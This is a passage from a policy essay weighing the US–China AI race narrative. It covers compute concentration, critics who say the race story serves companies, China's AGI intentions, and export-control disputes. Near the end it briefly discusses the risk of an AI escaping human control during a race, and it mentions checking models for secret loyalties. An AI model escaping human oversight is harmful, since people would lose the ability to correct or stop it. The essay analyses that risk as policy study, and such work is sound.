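Davidson and Hadshar also reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose AGI costs $50 billion to build and would earn $120 billion. Two companies could each take half the revenue and still make a profit, unless competition forced prices down too far. A government could also keep rivals fairly close to the leader by making the leader sell them the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. But every additional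 copy would give spies another target.

### Barak's case for distributing power from the start

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, accepts in his personal essay *All Watched Over* (July 2026) that greater intelligence takes more computing power, data and electricity. He worries that the few organisations that can afford these will capture most of the benefits, or that people will hand control to the AI itself. But he thinks people and their institutions can still decide how much efficiency to give up for individual freedom.

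Barak compares today's AI systems with the computers of the 1960s, which were large, expensive and tied to the military. Hobbyists in California wanted small, cheap machines that would give ordinary people more power, and they helped to create the personal computer. The hobbyists succeeded because computers became small enough to own, but he points out that the best AI systems keep getting larger, so the comparison is only partly encouraging.

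His best argument is against accepting concentrated power now, in order to beat China or make AI safe, with a plan to distribute it later. Barak compares this to violent revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule, and doubts that a centralised route can lead to "a decentralized future". The people in control would have to give up their power voluntarily when they had more of it than ever. He also points out that there really were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, but that Americans later regretted the freedoms they lost in the hunt for them.

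Barak wants distribution to be part of how companies build and deploy AI, but he doesn't say how. Davidson and Hadshar are more specific. A law could require the leading company to sell cheap access to models just below its best and allow outsiders to check for secret loyalties. These rules would be easier to pass while several companies can still compete and none is powerful enough to refuse.

### What losing one firm would cost

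If the United States lost its leading AI developer tomorrow, its lead over China would become that of the next American firm. If the leading developer is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, the country would keep eight months of that lead with a runner-up one month behind the leader, or six months with a runner-up three months behind. Losing a developer other than the leader would not shrink the lead at first.

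ChinaTalk roughly estimates the current American lead at nine months. The gap between the leading American firms is harder to express in months because it changes with every release. On 7 September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI equally, at 53 points on its index. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its own model, ahead of the other open Chinese models it listed.

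On those scores, losing Anthropic at the start of September would not have reduced America's lead. At the end of the month, it would have cut a lead of nearly 12 points by 5 until OpenAI or Google caught up. That loss would probably have been short-lived, since OpenAI's score was only three weeks old.

If a democracy lost one of its large AI companies, most of the company's staff and chips would still be in the country. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which could rent it to someone else. On a smaller scale, the Pentagon replaced Claude with other American models after it broke with Anthropic, although moving its classified work took more than six months. Losing Nvidia would be much worse, because so many developers rely on its chips. The argument that democracies need very large firms is therefore stronger for some suppliers than for the companies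 that build models.

Splitting every leading developer at once, by contrast, would leave no large one to take over. IFP estimates that each halving of computing power shortens the lead by 3.25 months, while Amodei's estimate is six months. The table starts from a nine-month lead over China and assumes that the firms are equally large, that each divides its chips equally, and that nothing else changes. A minus sign means China is ahead.

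| Change to all the leading American developers | Lead if a halving costs 3.25 months | Lead if a halving costs 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Every four merge into one | 15.5 | 21 |
| No change | 9 | 9 |
| Each splits into two | 5.75 | 3 |
| Each splits into four | 2.5 | −3 |
| Each splits into 16 | −4 | −15 |

The gain from merging is an upper limit, since the calculation leaves out bureaucracy, lost competition and China's response. The negative numbers probably overstate how far American firms would fall behind, because those firms could copy Chinese models as Chinese firms now copy American ones. A break-up that separated a company's advertising or shopping business from its AI laboratory wouldn't divide the chips, though it might cut off some of the money that pays for them.

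The example of losing one firm can't show that much smaller firms could keep America ahead, because the runner-up that takes over is itself a giant. Even DeepSeek, which became famous for achieving more with fewer resources, reportedly had about $1 billion worth of chips. Small firms might do better than the table suggests if they shared a large public data centre or could build on a bigger company's models, but nobody has tried this at the frontier. For now, a democratic lead probably needs several organisations with enormous computing power. It doesn't need any particular one of them, so a company that warns the country will lose if the government enforces the law against it is exaggerating its own importance.

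## The charge that the race story serves the companies that tell it

Scholars were criticising talk of an AI race years before Altman and Amodei wrote about democratic leadership. In a 2018 paper, "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described three dangers. Talk of a race could discourage countries from cooperating and might even start a race. If a race started, the competitors would be tempted to neglect safety. And if somebody won, power could end up with whichever group controlled the technology, a danger that an American victory wouldn't remove.

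Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which later became a book chapter. He objects to the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and wants to turn victory into lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

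### How belief in a race could start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because people who believe it may make it true. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) explains how this could happen. American companies tell Washington that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently at the leader's mercy, and Chinese officials can read those warnings too. Officials who believe them have reason to catch up by any means, including stealing models, or to stop the Americans, perhaps by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Werner agrees that AI is too powerful for America's rivals to have the advantage in it, but she thinks the rhetoric makes a dangerous response more likely.

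Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is also known as the stag hunt, which Graylin applies to the two countries in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, which feeds a hunter for a week, or catch a stag together, which feeds both for a month. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other hunter will cooperate, going for the stag is worth about 4p weeks of food, so it beats the hare whenever p is above a quarter. Graylin treats superintelligence as the stag, but this fits badly because an American company might build it without China's help. The game works better if the stag is an agreement to hold back. Talk of an unavoidable race then does harm by making cooperation less likely.

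How easily it ruins cooperation depends on what happens to a country that holds back alone. If its rival would then dominate it, and this would be as bad as losing eight weeks of food, cooperation is the better choice only if p is above three quarters. Two people can therefore agree about the game and still disagree about racing, because one of them is more afraid of Chinese domination.

Evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy is thin. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Werner pointed to a $47.5 billion chip fund that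 China announced in May 2024. But that was the government's third such investment in a decade, and the first came before Americans were talking much about an AI race. American chip controls also gave China a more direct reason to build its own chip industry than American rhetoric did.

The worry has spread beyond critics of the industry. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a June 2026 collection of essays from a Cambridge project directed by Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy. The contributors think the accuracy of the race framing matters less than its power to bring about a race and narrow political choices.

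### Who gains from the story

The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that technology companies and the defence establishment were using China as an argument against regulation. It quoted Sheryl Sandberg, who was Facebook's second-in-command in 2019 when she answered concern about the power of American technology companies by saying that nobody would break up the Chinese ones. In 2022 a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce said a federal privacy bill could hurt American competitiveness in the AI race with China.

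The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, published in 2025, argued that the race story was now bringing companies active support as well as protection from rules. Governments offered them investment, subsidies and faster construction of data centres. The companies also moved closer to the armed forces. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta offered its Llama models to national security agencies that November. Several people from the industry took government posts under Trump. AI Now fears that the largest AI firms will come to seem too strategically important for governments to let fail.

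This alliance of interests is real, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. A country with a dangerous rival would also want its army and its best technology companies to work together. The privacy bill is stronger evidence for the charge, because weak privacy protection for Americans seems unlikely to do much to restrain China. AI Now also reports that OpenAI threatened to relocate if the government didn't support it enough, which a company should find hard to do if it considers American leadership essential to freedom.

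*Mutually Assured Deregulation* takes a different approach. Gilad Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are in an arms race, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win it. He calls the idea that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions:

1. Moving faster now produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow innovation substantially.
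3. A faster country is a safer one, even without the rules.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he cites evidence that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. This shows that leads can shrink quickly, but test percentages are a poor measure of a lead because two models can score almost the same on an easy test and differ greatly on hard work.

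On the second assumption, he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. For AI developers, the cost depends on the rule. Having to publish safety plans probably costs a developer little, but a rule that lets a regulator block a model for six months could cost it a great deal.

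He disputes the third assumption by arguing that deregulation leaves a country exposed to AI-driven misinformation, easier bioweapons and eventually AI that nobody can control. But if AI abilities spread between countries within months, American rules alone can't keep dangerous ones out of the wrong hands for long, so he makes a better case for rules that several countries share. Sceptics of regulation still have to answer his argument, even if everything the companies say about China is true.

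In *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier makes the broader argument that AI is creating small arms races all over society. Brazil's courts began using AI to sort cases, then received more cases because people were using AI to file them. Academic journals use AI to help review papers written with AI. Schneier argues that "the house always wins" because any advantage is likely to be temporary, but everyone keeps paying for the technology.

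Schneier is writing mainly about these other places, where he says the century's most important AI arms race is happening, and his argument only partly carries over to the race between the United States and China. A chipmaker that could sell to both countries would profit whichever one led. Anthropic would not, because it doesn't sell in China and would lose customers elsewhere if Chinese models became the best. American AI companies could still profit from the effort to win, since governments pay for data centres and military AI whether or not the spending keeps America ahead.

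### The Transformer investigation

Yi-Ling Liu's 2026 investigation for Transformer added names and financial details to these criticisms. It draws on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Rendall and colleagues list the paper as "When the Chips Are Down", an unpublished manuscript dated 28 April 2026.

Liu describes two groups that used the race narrative for different purposes. Under Biden, Eric Schmidt's organisation, the research centres RAND and CSET, and Anthropic's leaders influenced a policy of holding China back. Many in this group thought AGI was close and would give its first owner a decisive advantage. Under Trump, people connected to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter Thiel had more influence, and several doubted that AGI was close. David Sacks, then White House AI chief, thought winning meant getting the world to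 run on American technology. Liu quotes Samm Sacks on how useful China was to both groups: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

She also shows how some people profited from the race. Palantir, whose chief executive said America had to dominate AI or leave it to China and Russia, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

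Liu assembled the article's history from public statements, other journalists' investigations and interviews. This method works well for showing who said what and who gained, but it is much weaker for showing that the narrative caused a policy, because it has no comparison group. The five China specialists she interviewed or quoted at length are all sceptical of the usual race story, and she gives supporters' views only through their published statements. State AI bills and the Senate's vote on a moratorium suggest that invoking China often isn't enough for a proposal to succeed.

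Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for Liu's post. The foundation helped fund both CSET and RAND, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic, where its founder now works. Liu names Anthropic's Dario Amodei as a key promoter of the race narrative, which suggests that these links did not soften the article. The foundation is also concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, so it may welcome an attack on arguments against regulation.

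These criticisms are not fully independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write the 2018 warning, wrote "The Most Dangerous Fiction" and co-wrote the paper behind Liu's article. Abiri cites him, as do Rendall and colleagues. The critics may all be right, but much of what they say about China's intentions comes from one small group of researchers.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's official plans show that its government wants to lead in AI, but not that it is racing to build superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 plan was openly competitive, and *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that the plan aimed for a $150 billion AI industry by 2030. So Americans did not invent the competition, even if some of them exaggerated its goal.

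The later documents are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, however, China says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has not ruled AGI out, though the wording is cautious and the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which need not mean a machine that can do everything.

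Estimates of the American and Chinese shares of the world's AI computing power differ widely. *Foreign Affairs* reports that American firms control about 70 per cent and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a Chinese institute, CAICT, which gives China 39 per cent of "intelligent" computing capacity and the United States 31 per cent. The two sets of figures may measure different things, since a firm can control data centres abroad and a broad definition could include many weak chips. The *Foreign Affairs* figures are closer to other estimates of the two countries' AI chips.

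Neither figure is evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. If China has only a tenth of the world's AI computing power, it is badly placed to win a contest that depends on scale. If it has more than the United States, it has not concentrated that power on building the best model, since American models were still ahead in 2026.

Chinese developers also spend much less. Zhipu AI, one of the country's best-known developers, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Zhipu isn't representative of the whole country, since Alibaba and ByteDance are far richer, and Amadori and colleagues cite a trillion-yuan investment announced by the state-owned Bank of China. But much of China's AI money goes into adoption and factories, which fits Jeffrey Ding's view that the spread of a technology matters more than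 its invention.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, so Americans are not alone in wanting it. However, several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that making language models ever larger will produce it. A government whose advisers disagree this much has less reason to put all its resources into huge data centres.

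China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip reveals more than these statements. After the United States allowed sales, the Chinese government required companies to get its approval before buying. In 2026, Graylin cited remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that China had not yet bought any. If Beijing thought superintelligence was two years away and would decide who ruled the world, it would probably have bought every chip it could get. It seems to care more about becoming independent of American suppliers, which makes sense if it expects a long contest.

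Other evidence from 2026 suggests a closer contest. Graylin thinks the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from about a year to two or three months, well below ChinaTalk's estimate of nine months. He also reports that Beijing has pushed some leading developers to make their models work on Chinese chips. He thinks these companies compete commercially, mostly with each other, but concedes that the state can redirect them when it thinks vital interests are at stake. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and they say only that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public".

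Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees both a race among a handful of companies and a race between two superpowers, and thinks nobody properly regulates either. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* said that some people "on both sides" see a race, but denied that this view drives most American policy.

Public evidence indicates that China is competing hard to lead in AI as an industry and as a source of national strength, but it has not behaved like a country that expects to win or lose everything by building superintelligence first. The strongest version of the race narrative is therefore wrong about China, or at least unproven, though the modest version is roughly right. Companies often move from the modest claim to the strong one without giving the additional evidence it requires.

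### What defenders can say in reply

A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund investments are consistent with what he wrote, since someone who sincerely expected a huge demand for chips and electricity would invest in them. The critics' arguments could also be dismissed because of their interests. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and Abiri works at a Chinese university.

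Defenders can also point to what China already does without AGI, including its well-documented repression in Xinjiang. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, writes that Chinese law makes companies secretly share sensitive data with the state, and that cooperation between civilian firms and the army is helping a military build-up. These are reasons to deny Beijing surveillance tools and military chips whether or not it wants superintelligence.

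The best reply is that a country can gain from AGI without trying to build it first. Suppose an American company develops AGI in 2028 and Chinese companies copy it three months later, through distillation, theft or their own research. China would then have AGI without having raced for it. It might even use AGI better than the United States, since it is good at industrial production and accounts for more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Taiwan and Chinese dissidents could therefore be in danger even if Beijing is not racing today.

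This reply is right about the danger but doesn't support going faster. If China can copy whatever America builds, each American advance also speeds up China's. The sensible response would be to slow the copying by protecting the models, and Werner already considered the security of model weights the most important part of keeping an American lead. Anthropic asks for such protection too. Companies that use the same danger as a reason to avoid safety rules have a much weaker case, especially if those rules would require better security.

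### What Anthropic and Nvidia's disagreement shows

The large AI companies want different policies towards China, which is evidence against explaining the race narrative by a single industry interest. Anthropic wants stricter limits on chip sales, while Nvidia calls such controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Oracle, which sells data-centre services, disliked the Biden administration's export rules. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tighter controls.

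Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want America to win, but each defines winning in a way that helps its business. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips, while Nvidia loses a very large market if it can't sell to them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that licence requirements for the H20 chip led Nvidia to take a charge of several billion dollars for unsold stock. Nvidia has also encouraged other countries to build "sovereign AI" with their own data centres, which would need many chips.

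The dispute over chips is also a real disagreement about facts. The Fulcrum, which defends controlled sales, says the H200 is six times as powerful as the best chip available in China but only about a tenth as powerful as the best American and allied ones. A supporter of Nvidia can conclude that selling it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology without giving away the lead. Anthropic can answer that a chip six times as powerful as anything else those companies can get will help them enormously. The two sides disagree about whether Chinese firms would build their own chips more slowly if they could buy Nvidia's. Beijing's reluctance to approve purchases weakens Nvidia's argument, because it suggests that Beijing means to build its own chips either way.

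Self-interest explains Anthropic's position less well than Nvidia's. Transformer connects Tarun Chhabra, who now runs national security policy at Anthropic, with the first chip controls in 2022, when he was a government official. He supported them before he worked for a company that might benefit. Anthropic also stopped serving Chinese-owned firms at a cost to itself and asked for a regulator that could block its own models. These choices don't prove that its leaders are right, and a rule that hurts every company can still hurt the largest ones least. But the choices are hard to explain if Anthropic warns about China only to help its business.

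The split also shows why the narrative has lasted through two administrations with opposite chip policies. Almost nobody in Washington will oppose the goal of beating China, and the narrative leaves the method open, so each company can support the goal and propose its own way to reach it. "Beating China" is therefore a poor reason for any policy until somebody explains how that policy would help and what would happen without it.

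### The triple risk of racing

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues described three risks the United States would face if it really did race for superintelligence: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI.

At most one country can win the race, and it might not be America. That alone is a weak reason not to race, since a country that stays out will lose to one that races. It becomes a good reason if China isn't racing yet and would start in response to an American sprint.

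The risk of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't easily measure a rival's AI, so both sides could enter a conflict believing they would win. If one country seemed close to a decisive advantage, the other might attack its data centres or chip supply to prevent it. Even an unjustified fear of such an advantage could make leaders act hastily in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would start a war over something its leaders still regard as science fiction, but they think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

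The third risk is that the AI escapes human control and neither country wins. Racing leaves less time for safety research and makes competitors more secretive. The paper quotes a 2025 warning that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control, which would amount to "global Russian roulette". Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two of the warning's three authors, had both told Washington that America must win. They evidently knew how dangerous a race could be, so it is harder to dismiss the fear of losing control as something only the industry's opponents believe.

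Aschenbrenner had argued that a big American lead would reduce this risk, because the United States could use part of the lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack before America got that far, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

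They don't think the race is inevitable, or that it has clearly begun. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in one, since it has loosened its chip controls several times. They want both governments to bring Chinese experts into existing discussions of AI safety, and they want the United States to share methods of keeping AI under control even if China offers nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

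This proposal would make sense even if the critics were wrong about China's intentions, since no government benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Its serious drawback is that methods for making AI obey its owners also make it more useful to owners who want to watch and repress people. Sharing them with Beijing could therefore make life worse for people in China while lowering the risk to everyone else.
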